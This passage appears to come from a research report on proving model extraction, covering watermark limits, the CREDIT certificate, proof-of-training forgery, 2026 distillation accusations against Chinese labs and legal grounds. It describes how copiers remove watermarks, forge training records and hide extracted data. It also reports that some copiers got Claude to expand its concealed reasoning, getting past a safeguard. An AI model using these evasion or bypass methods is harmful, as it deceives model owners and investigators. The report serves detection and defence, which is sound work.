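At a false-positive rate (α) of 1%, the detector misses at least 99% of marked texts if the model always gives the same reply, and at least 90% if it has ten equally likely replies. With a hundred equally likely replies, this minimum miss rate falls to zero. Two prompts with ten equally likely replies each give a hundred combinations, so an owner can often overcome this limit by pooling a few answers. These figures are for the victim model's own text, and the mark in a surrogate's text is usually weaker.

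A classifier that returns only a label has little room for a mark in each answer. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Black-Box Model Ownership Verification through Information Theory*, derived a limit for marks that are unrelated to the true class. With C classes,

I(label; mark | true class) ≤ log C − I(label; true class)

where I is mutual information. For ten equally common classes, log C is 3.32 bits. If a classifier is right 95% of the time and spreads its errors evenly, its labels have at most 0.45 bits left for the mark. At 99% accuracy, 0.11 bits are left, and at 100%, none.

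Label-only tests are still possible despite this limit, which Hu and colleagues call a "capacity crisis". The limit applies to each answer, so a thousand answers at 99% accuracy could together carry up to about 110 bits. It also depends on the classifier's accuracy on the inputs that carry the mark, and an owner may accept wrong labels on a few secret inputs that customers never send. But the limit is a problem when the secret inputs have to resemble ordinary ones, as they do in schemes designed to pass the mark to surrogates.

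In an experiment that illustrates the conflict, they rotated 250 CIFAR-10 images from a single class, trained the victim model to give them wrong or random labels, and then distilled a surrogate from it.

| Labels planted on the rotated images | Victim's accuracy | Labels matched by victim | Labels matched by surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.8% | 9% | not tested |
| The same wrong class for all | 82.5% | 95% | 47% |
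| A random class for each | 91.6% | 92% | 13% |

The surrogate learned the wrong class fairly well, but using that class lowered the victim's accuracy by 11 points. Random labels lowered accuracy much less, but the surrogate matched hardly more of them than an unmarked model would.

As a remedy, Hu and colleagues read the mark from the probabilities of the top few classes. Their method sets the winning class aside, uses a secret key to divide the others into two groups, and compares the groups' average probabilities. It detected 99.5% of marked models on average against a range of removal attacks, and lowered accuracy by at most 0.3%. But the method works only if the suspect model returns probabilities, and a copier can choose to return only labels.

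Li, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *MOVE*, call it "impossible to accurately identify model stealing" from labels alone. They remark on this without proving it, and it follows from their requirement that a watermark be harmless, meaning that the marked victim should behave like a model trained on the same data without the mark. If the two models give the same labels, nobody can find the mark in those labels. But the victim may still differ from a competitor's model in ways that nobody planted. The conferrable adversarial examples of Lukas and colleagues exploit such differences, and they needed only labels to identify surrogates made by ordinary extraction.

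### Watermarks, defences and transferable attacks

Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, asked which learning tasks allow a watermark at all. In their model, the owner trains a classifier and prepares some secret questions. An adversary receives the classifier and has to answer the questions as an independent model would. A watermark exists if:

- the classifier is accurate;
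- someone with as much computing power as the owner can train a model from scratch that answers the questions with few errors;
- an adversary with some smaller amount of computing power makes many errors, even with the owner's classifier to hand;
- this adversary can't tell the questions from ordinary inputs.

Every learnable task provably allows at least one of three things: a watermark, an adversarial defence or a transferable attack. With an adversarial defence, an adversary can either answer trick questions correctly or recognise them. A transferable attack is a set of ordinary-looking questions that fools every model trained within a given budget. It can't prove provenance because independent models fail it too, but a dishonest accuser could use it to claim that those models were copied.

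The proof treats the test as a game between the owner and the adversary, each of whom can choose any program up to a certain size. Such a game always has an equilibrium. If the adversary does well at that equilibrium, the proof turns its strategy into a defence. If the owner does well, the owner's questions are a watermark if independent models can answer them, or a transferable attack if they can't.

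The theorem guarantees that the watermark will resist only very weak adversaries. If learning the task takes a program of size S, the guarantee covers only adversaries whose programs are smaller than roughly √S. If S is a trillion operations, that limit is about a million, a millionth of what the owner uses. Training a surrogate will usually take far more.

Głuch and colleagues also construct a specific watermark, with a similar gap in computing power between owner and adversary. For a task of complexity d and an error rate ε, the owner needs about d/ε operations, and the watermark resists adversaries with at most d/100, too few to learn the task themselves. At an error rate of 1%, the owner has roughly 10,000 times as much computing power as these adversaries. A useful theorem about extraction would have to cover adversaries whose computing power is close to the owner's.

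It may also be hard to make the questions look ordinary. *The Fingerprinting Paradox* (2026) studies how customers can check whether a provider has altered a model. These checks use inputs whose labels change easily when the model changes, and the paper proves that this sensitivity helps the provider recognise them. For the methods it covers, the best possible detector would tell test inputs from genuine ones with at least 53% to 71% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

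Something similar could happen in a provenance test. Suppose independent models disagree with the victim on 90% of the test inputs but on only 10% of ordinary inputs. A copier with a close surrogate could also run an independent model and use its answer whenever the two disagree. Most answers on the test inputs would then come from the independent model. But this copier needs a fairly good independent model, and may gain little from having copied the victim.

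### What does CREDIT certify?

Shen and colleagues present *CREDIT* as the first certified ownership verification against extraction. The owner adds random Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to the embeddings that the victim returns. A judge then estimates the mutual information I between the suspect's embeddings and these noisy ones. Because of the noise, I can't exceed

β = nΔ²/(2σ²)

where n is the number of test inputs and Δ is the greatest distance between the victim's embeddings of any two inputs. The judge declares the suspect a surrogate if I is above the threshold

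τ = β · [1 − ρ · exp(−Qβ/(ηdn))]

Here Q is the assumed number of queries the copier made, d is the length of the embeddings, and ρ and η are constants between 0 and 1.

The ceiling β applies to every model, because a suspect's embeddings can't contain more information about the victim's noisy embeddings than the input does, so it can't separate surrogates from independent models. Shen and colleagues show that the ceiling is tight using a function that returns its input and copies nothing from the victim. An independent model whose embeddings preserve most of the input could therefore have high mutual information with the victim. Their worked example also reaches only about a quarter of β, so a threshold close to β would miss every surrogate there.

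The error bounds have to do the separating. If I_ind and I_sur are the expected estimates for an independent model and a surrogate, the bounds are

false positive rate ≤ exp(−2n(τ − I_ind)²/C²)

share of surrogates missed ≤ exp(−2n(I_sur − τ)²/C²)

where C depends on the estimator. The proof of the first bound takes I_ind to be below τ, and the final version sets it to about zero. The proof of the second assumes that the surrogate is "sufficiently close" to the victim for I_sur to exceed τ. The theorem doesn't show that either condition holds. If an attack leaves I_sur below τ, using more inputs only makes the test more certain to miss the surrogate.

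The bounds are also loose for the surrogates in the paper's own experiments. One surrogate had an estimated I of 2.29, while an independent model in another experiment had an estimate of about 0.05. With 1,000 test inputs and the smallest estimator setting that Shen and colleagues tried, C is about 97. A threshold halfway between the two estimates would guarantee only that each error rate is below about 76%. Lowering both bounds to 1% would take around 40,000 inputs.

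The test performed much better than these guarantees. On CIFAR-10, it had an AUC of 1.0 for all four architectures, while the older watermarks and fingerprints in the same comparison scored between 0.41 and 0.80. The noise lowered the victim's accuracy by about one percentage point at most. Shen and colleagues also altered surrogates to reduce their mutual information with the victim. Even when they allowed a 10% loss of accuracy, the mutual information fell only from 2.29 to 2.20 and the AUC stayed at 1.0.

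These results don't test the threshold, since an AUC measures only whether surrogates score higher than independent models. The surrogates in the alteration experiment were about 73% accurate before alteration, while the protected CIFAR-10 victims in the main experiments were between 92% and 95% accurate. A copier with a better surrogate might be able to lose more accuracy to hide the copying, or the surrogate might start with a stronger connection to the victim. The certificate also doesn't cover rivals who trained on similar data.

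Shen and colleagues suggest that an owner who sets Q to 5,000 can identify any surrogate trained with at least 5,000 queries. This works only if I_sur exceeds τ for every such surrogate, whatever attack produced it, but they tested only two attacks.

### Making removal as expensive as training

A generic defence only needs to catch useful surrogates, and its signal doesn't have to be permanent. If removing the signal costs about as much as independently training an equally good model, copying saves nothing, so the owner has little to fear from copiers who remove it.

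Let R(a) be the attacker's lowest cost, including queries, for turning the victim's answers into a model that has accuracy a and that the test doesn't flag. Let T(a) be the attacker's lowest cost for reaching accuracy a without the victim. The defence succeeds if R(a) is close to T(a) at every useful accuracy and the false positive rate stays low.

Suppose independent training costs $10 million. If extraction and removal together cost $700,000, the copier saves 93%, and the defence has failed even if it catches every copier who doesn't try to hide. If they cost $9 million, the $1 million saved may not be worth the legal risk.

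The total variation limit is compatible with such a defence. Anyone willing to spend T(a) can train an independent model, so no test could catch everyone with that much money. D only has to be large for surrogates that cost much less than T(a) to make.

A test might work against every extraction attack if a surrogate can't easily lose what identifies it without also losing what makes it useful. Entangled watermarks are designed to link the two, but attackers have found easy ways around them. The marks in the weights of Chang and colleagues' student models are more encouraging because they survived further training, but nobody has yet measured how hard they would be to remove deliberately.

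The main reason to doubt that any test can work against every attack is that an attacker who wants an accurate model doesn't need the victim's peculiarities. The victim's answers are valuable mostly because they are correct, and a good model trained independently also gives correct answers. A surrogate could therefore, in principle, lose everything that identifies it as a copy without becoming less accurate.

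The cost of this probably depends on how easily the copier can check answers. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check them, so the copier can discard the victim's mistakes and continue training on correct solutions. With medical images, it may take a specialist to notice a mistake, so the copier may have to accept the victim's errors. The cost criterion may therefore be achievable only for some tasks.

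To prove that a defence meets it, researchers would need a lower bound on R(a) that covers every possible procedure, including those nobody has thought of. They can rarely prove such bounds outright, so the result would probably rest on a hardness assumption, as Karchmer's theorem on monitoring queries does. A typical proof would show that anyone who can remove the signal with few resources can also train a good model with few resources. That is difficult here because the copier has the victim's answers, which an independent developer lacks. The proof would have to show that these answers barely reduce the resources the copier needs to get a good model without the signal.

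Existing theorems address parts of this question. The guarantee by Adi and colleagues compares the effort needed to remove a backdoor with the effort needed to train a model, but it doesn't cover surrogates trained from scratch. Głuch and colleagues' definition of a watermark explicitly limits the adversary's computing power, but their theorem applies only to adversaries with far less computing power than the owner.

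Researchers could also test the criterion by experiment:

1. They train several hundred independent models and use them to set the threshold. Some of these models should share the victim's public base network or learn from similar data.
2. They give teams of copiers budgets of, say, 1%, 10% and 50% of the cost of independent training. The copiers know how the test works, but not the owner's secret, and can use any method.
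3. For each budget, they compare the best surrogate that passes the test with the best model that someone can train independently for the same money.

The defence has failed if the surrogate is clearly better at any budget, because copying is then still worthwhile. If the surrogate is never better, the defence has worked against these copiers, though others may find a cheaper method. The budgets have to include data and labelling, because Shafran and colleagues found that copiers often save less on these than researchers assume. Nobody could afford to train hundreds of frontier language models for such an experiment, so researchers would have to extrapolate from smaller models.

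Published evaluations usually measure how much accuracy a surrogate loses when the copier removes the signal. Lukas and colleagues counted removal as successful if it lowered accuracy by at most five percentage points. But a surrogate that loses five points could still be far better than any model the copier could have trained independently for the same money, or it could be worse.

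## Can records prove copying when the model cannot?

A copier can remove a watermark from a surrogate but can't delete the owner's log of who queried the original model. The log exists whether the copier sent random photographs or requests for reasoning, even if the copier later added reinforcement learning. Every extraction attack requires someone to collect the original model's answers, which the owner's records cover, and someone to train a surrogate on them, which the suspect's records cover.

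### What the owner's logs contain

In February 2026, Anthropic blamed three Chinese developers for about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. According to Just Security, OpenAI complained to a US House committee the same month that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions.

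Anthropic relied on network addresses, infrastructure and request metadata (the technical details that accompany a query). The accounts allegedly linked to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent identical, synchronised traffic, and Anthropic says it traced them to specific researchers. In Moonshot's case, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. The timing of MiniMax's traffic was consistent with the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half the traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

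These clues differ in strength. Unrelated customers of one reseller may share a network address, and anyone can enter someone else's name on a form. Records held by a bank or a cloud provider are better evidence, because neither the owner nor the suspect controls them. Anthropic says other companies saw the same actors on their own platforms, which helps, but it published no raw logs, so outsiders have to trust its account even though it competes with those it accuses.

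The alleged campaigns then grew. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges, as Constantin reported in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026). Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) gives these totals:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges |
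|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

Resellers make it harder to assign such traffic to a company. Some accounts in Alibaba's pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so showing that Alibaba sent one request through an account doesn't show that it sent them all. SenseTime, another Chinese developer, allegedly bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. In such a case the log identifies the people who asked the questions, and they may never have heard of the company that trained on the answers. Log evidence therefore depends on how the copier obtained the data, though not on how it trained the model.

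### From an exchange to a trained model

Even a correctly attributed exchange may not be a training example. Anthropic says Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Moonshot allegedly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days and presented the replies as coming from its Kimi model. Anthropic says Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of these exchanges for training.

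That kind of forwarding could also mislead a provenance test. A judge who queried Kimi through its public interface might receive Claude's answers and find a nearly perfect match. This would show that Moonshot was passing off Claude's answers as Kimi's, but not that Kimi had learned from them. An owner could check for forwarding by sending the suspect model a unique sentence and searching the owner's logs for it.

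Logs sometimes cover the training too, because the copier uses the victim model as an assistant. Anthropic reports that SenseTime had Claude write its distillation pipeline and launch and monitor training runs. Such a record is much stronger evidence than a count of exchanges, because it shows what happened to the answers. Anthropic also says that Alibaba's transcripts helped train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but it doesn't explain how it connected them to those releases.

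The US National Security Agency, Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and FBI made similar claims in an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". For DeepSeek and Moonshot, they listed the American models that had served as teachers, but didn't explain how they knew that a particular student had learned from them. They may have secret evidence that outsiders can't assess.

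The dates in the DeepSeek list are inconsistent. The agencies say DeepSeek used the listed teachers between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, and they date R1's release to early 2025. But the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, too late for the original R1 to have learned from either. DeepSeek kept updating V3 after its first release, so the agencies may have meant a later version.

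Timing is also central to the dispute over Moonshot's Kimi K3, which US officials say learned from Claude Fable 5. Fable became public on July 1 and K3 on July 15. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, who joked that the company must therefore have trained a frontier model in a record 15 days.

Xian's reply is a good answer to the claim that K3 is essentially a copy of Fable 5. It doesn't rule out a smaller contribution from Fable 5, because a developer can fine-tune a nearly finished model on new answers in days. K3 may also have learned from older Claude models. Anthropic's September report describes campaigns against its Opus models, which were available earlier.

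Sometimes the clearest evidence that a model was trained on another model's outputs comes from its developers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material for smaller Qwen models. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o's plans to train a model that coordinates programming agents.

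A published method like this establishes that the developers collected the data and trained on it, so no provenance test is needed. But it covers only the model in the paper, which may have little connection to the company's main product. Developers who expect a lawsuit will also disclose less.

### How much did the answers help?

The scale of a distillation campaign is a poor measure of its benefit, although the agencies infer from the "sheer scale" of these campaigns that distillation is the core of the companies' development. Another Shanghai Jiao Tong University team made 10,750 bilingual examples from about 5,000 answers by OpenAI's o1 and used them to further train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. A small, well-chosen collection can therefore be useful, while a collection of millions may be mostly repetition. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February account could have helped it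 a lot or hardly at all.

One US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. In *How distillation is used today*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert points to a further difficulty, "teacher ambiguity": open-weight models are now strong enough to serve as teachers, so a developer can distil without using Claude or GPT at all.

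To measure the gain directly, someone would have to retrain the suspect model without the disputed answers and compare the two versions. Only the developer has the means to do this, and it would be extremely expensive for a frontier model. Scaled-down versions would give a rough estimate.

The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to the February accusations when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. In September, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, which published Chan's (2026) *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*. In that article, China's Foreign Ministry urged the US to avoid "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited the country's progress to technological self-reliance.

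China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. At talks in July, Chinese officials had told the US they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, but they made no firm commitments. These statements defend distillation in general and don't address the account data.

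Critics outside the Chinese government have other objections. Several AI experts quoted by Shen called the accusations against Moonshot "political" or "reckless" and said that US officials hadn't justified them. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* reports that Anthropic has been accused of hypocrisy because AI developers commonly train on copyrighted material without permission. That accusation may affect who deserves sympathy, but it isn't evidence that the logs are inaccurate.

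### Using the logs to direct a test

Logs can make a weak provenance test much stronger. The token-counting test of Sander and colleagues needed far less watermarked training data when the owner had kept the text it gave the copier. The gradient test from *Watermark Basins* worked best when it used the subject and instructions of the training data. A log supplies the text, the subject and the instructions. According to Anthropic, Alibaba attached the same fixed prompt to each request.

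Logs also change what a test result means. Suppose they make it 80% likely that a company trained its model on the victim's answers. The owner then runs a test that detects 45% of such models and wrongly flags 0.1% of others. A positive result raises the probability to

0.8 · 0.45 / (0.8 · 0.45 + 0.2 · 0.001) ≈ 99.9%

while a negative result lowers it only to about 69%. The calculation assumes that the test's errors are unrelated to whatever made the logs look suspicious. If the company had innocently bought a dataset containing the victim's text, for instance, the same purchase could explain both.

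### Proof from the suspect's side

The developer of the suspect model knows how it was made. Researchers have proposed that developers keep a detailed log of training so they can later show they did the work, an approach called proof of learning or proof of training.

Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*, define a training record with four parts:

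- the method that produced the starting weights;
- the training algorithm, including the architecture and all settings;
- the trajectory, a series of saved checkpoints M₁ to Mₙ;
- the data for each stretch between two checkpoints.

In an honest record, each checkpoint follows from the one before:

Mᵢ₊₁ = Mᵢ + Tᵢ(Mᵢ, Dᵢ) + zᵢ

Tᵢ is the change that the training algorithm computes from the current weights and the data Dᵢ. The last term, zᵢ, is a small error, at most B, that arises because graphics processors don't give exactly repeatable results. A judge can pick a stretch of the record, rerun the training and check that the result lies within B of the next checkpoint.

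The judge needs to rerun only a random sample. If a developer has falsified 50 of 1,000 stretches, rerunning 50 at random will catch at least one falsified stretch about 93% of the time, using a twentieth of the original computation.

### How forgers beat the early schemes

Someone who steals a finished model has no training record and must forge one. Researchers hoped that a convincing forgery would take at least as much work as honest training. But several groups, including Fang and colleagues in 2023, found ways to forge a record that passes the rerunning check with less work. Chang, Jiang and colleagues reported in 2024 that nobody had fixed the problem.

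A thief can exploit the tolerance B to forge a training record. Suppose the stolen weights lie 100 units from a random starting point and the judge accepts errors up to 0.1. The thief draws a straight line between the two points, places a checkpoint every 0.1 units, and records real training data and a near-zero learning rate for each step. When the judge reruns any step, the weights barely move, so they end up within 0.1 of the next checkpoint. All 1,000 steps pass, even though the thief never trained the model.

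A judge can reject records with such tiny steps, but a thief has other options. Other schemes check whether the trajectory has the statistical properties of real training, so developers don't have to hand over private data. Chang, Jiang and colleagues defeated this approach by slightly modifying a known attack.

They then sorted the feasible forgeries that existing schemes miss into two types. In the first, the thief manipulates the training algorithm so that it leads to the stolen weights. The data then have less influence on the trajectory than in honest training, which the researchers express as

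I(D; trajectory) > I(D′; trajectory′)

where I is mutual information and the primes mark the forged record. The straight line is an extreme case, because its checkpoints would be the same whatever the data were. In the second type, the thief fabricates data that push the weights in the required direction. Such data don't resemble real examples of the task.

Both types have the same weakness. From a forged algorithm and trajectory, it is hard to reconstruct realistic data that would have produced that trajectory. The researchers turn this into a test that needs no private training data:

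1. The judge takes a stretch of the trajectory, from Mᵢ to Mᵢ₊ₖ.
2. The judge generates synthetic data and adjusts them until training on them from Mᵢ ends close to Mᵢ₊ₖ.
3. The judge trains new models on the synthetic data and measures their accuracy on real test examples.
4. If several people claim the model, the judge recognises the one whose record gives the highest accuracy.

In experiments, the procedure withstood the attacks that had defeated earlier schemes, and it worked better with larger models and more complex datasets. The experiments used classical networks and datasets, so it's uncertain whether anyone could afford to use it on a large language model. The analysis covers only the forgeries in its threat model.

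### Honest training on extracted answers

These schemes establish who trained a particular model. That helps against a thief who stole the weights, but a copier who extracted a model did train the surrogate. The copier can log the random starting weights, the algorithm, every checkpoint and the transfer set. This record passes every check without forgery because each step follows from the last and the data look realistic, with suitable inputs and mostly correct labels.

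To detect extraction, the judge would have to ask where the training data came from. A copier who hands over the true data runs a serious risk, because the judge can compare it with the owner's query log, and long passages of generated text hardly ever match by chance. An innocent developer might have a few matches in text collected from the web, but these would probably trace back to many unrelated customers. Thousands of matches from a group of coordinated accounts would be very hard to explain innocently.

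A cautious copier would therefore change the record or the data. Several methods are possible:

- The copier could replace the victim's answers in the record with other texts. Rerunning the affected stretches should expose this, but there may be few of them. If the copier used the answers in only 5 of 1,000 stretches, 50 random checks would find one of those about 23% of the time. The judge should concentrate on the late stages of training, where developers usually add such data.
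- The copier could have another model rewrite the answers before training. Exact matches would then disappear, though the prompts might still match the owner's log.
- The copier could attribute the answers to an open-weight teacher. The judge could put some of the prompts to that teacher and see whether its answers are similar.
- The copier could train a private model on the victim's answers and let it write the data for the public one. The public model's record would then be completely truthful.

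The last method resembles the second extraction that defeated DAWN. The judge can counter it only by demanding the training records of every model that supplied data, and of every model that supplied data to those. The starting weights raise the same problem because, under the definition above, a developer may begin with an existing model whose maker may not have kept records.

Training records may be more useful for clearing developers who didn't copy. If a developer has published timestamped commitments to its checkpoints, it can reveal a checkpoint that predates the victim's release and already performs about as well as the final model. The victim could then have contributed at most the improvement made after that checkpoint. Moonshot could support its 15-day argument this way if it had published commitments to K3's checkpoints before July, although that wouldn't answer the claims about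 older Claude models.

### Legal grounds and the power to demand records

How much proof an owner needs depends on the legal claim. Breach of contract may require the least. Anthropic says the February campaigns violated its terms of use and its regional restrictions, and logs alone could establish that. OpenAI and Anthropic also restrict the use of answers to develop competing models, with some exceptions. To enforce that restriction, an owner has to show what happened to the answers after they were collected.

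A trade secret claim requires the owner to have kept something secret and the suspect to have obtained it improperly. Ordinary answers are a weak basis for a claim, since every customer sees them, and the US Defend Trade Secrets Act does not treat reverse engineering as improper in itself. Hidden reasoning is a stronger basis. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek recovered Claude's concealed reasoning by saving the coded references to it and getting Claude to expand them in a new session. Bypassing a safeguard this way looks much less like ordinary reverse engineering, though the owner would still have to show that the reasoning qualifies as a trade secret.

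Copyright is the most doubtful legal ground. Karim (2026), in *Stealing the mind of a machine*, notes that copyright requires human authorship, as a US court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. If nobody owns copyright in a model's answers, training on them doesn't infringe copyright, at least under traditional doctrine. Karim adds that distillation copies a model's behaviour, and copyright doesn't protect functional processes.

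In a US civil case, the owner generally has to show that a claim is more likely true than not. A fingerprint match may not meet that standard, even if the test has a low false positive rate. In the earlier example of ten copies among a thousand suspects, a flagged model was slightly more likely to be independent than copied. Logs that single out one suspect can supply the missing evidence. Before admitting expert evidence, US federal courts also consider whether the method has a known error rate. This would be a problem for a fingerprint whose inventors tested it on six independent models, which are too few to estimate a false positive rate precisely.

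Neither of Anthropic's reports cites a provenance test on a suspect model. Anthropic bases its case on accounts, traffic and what the accused allegedly asked Claude to do, so the case gives little indication of how a court would treat statistical evidence from the suspect model.

A court may help most by ordering a developer to hand over its training data and weights. In US civil cases, judges can order the parties to produce relevant documents, and can restrict who sees them if they contain business secrets. If a company refuses, the judge can treat the disputed facts as proven. But under China's Data Security Law, companies need official approval to give foreign courts data stored in China. A Chinese developer might therefore be unable to comply even if its records would clear it.
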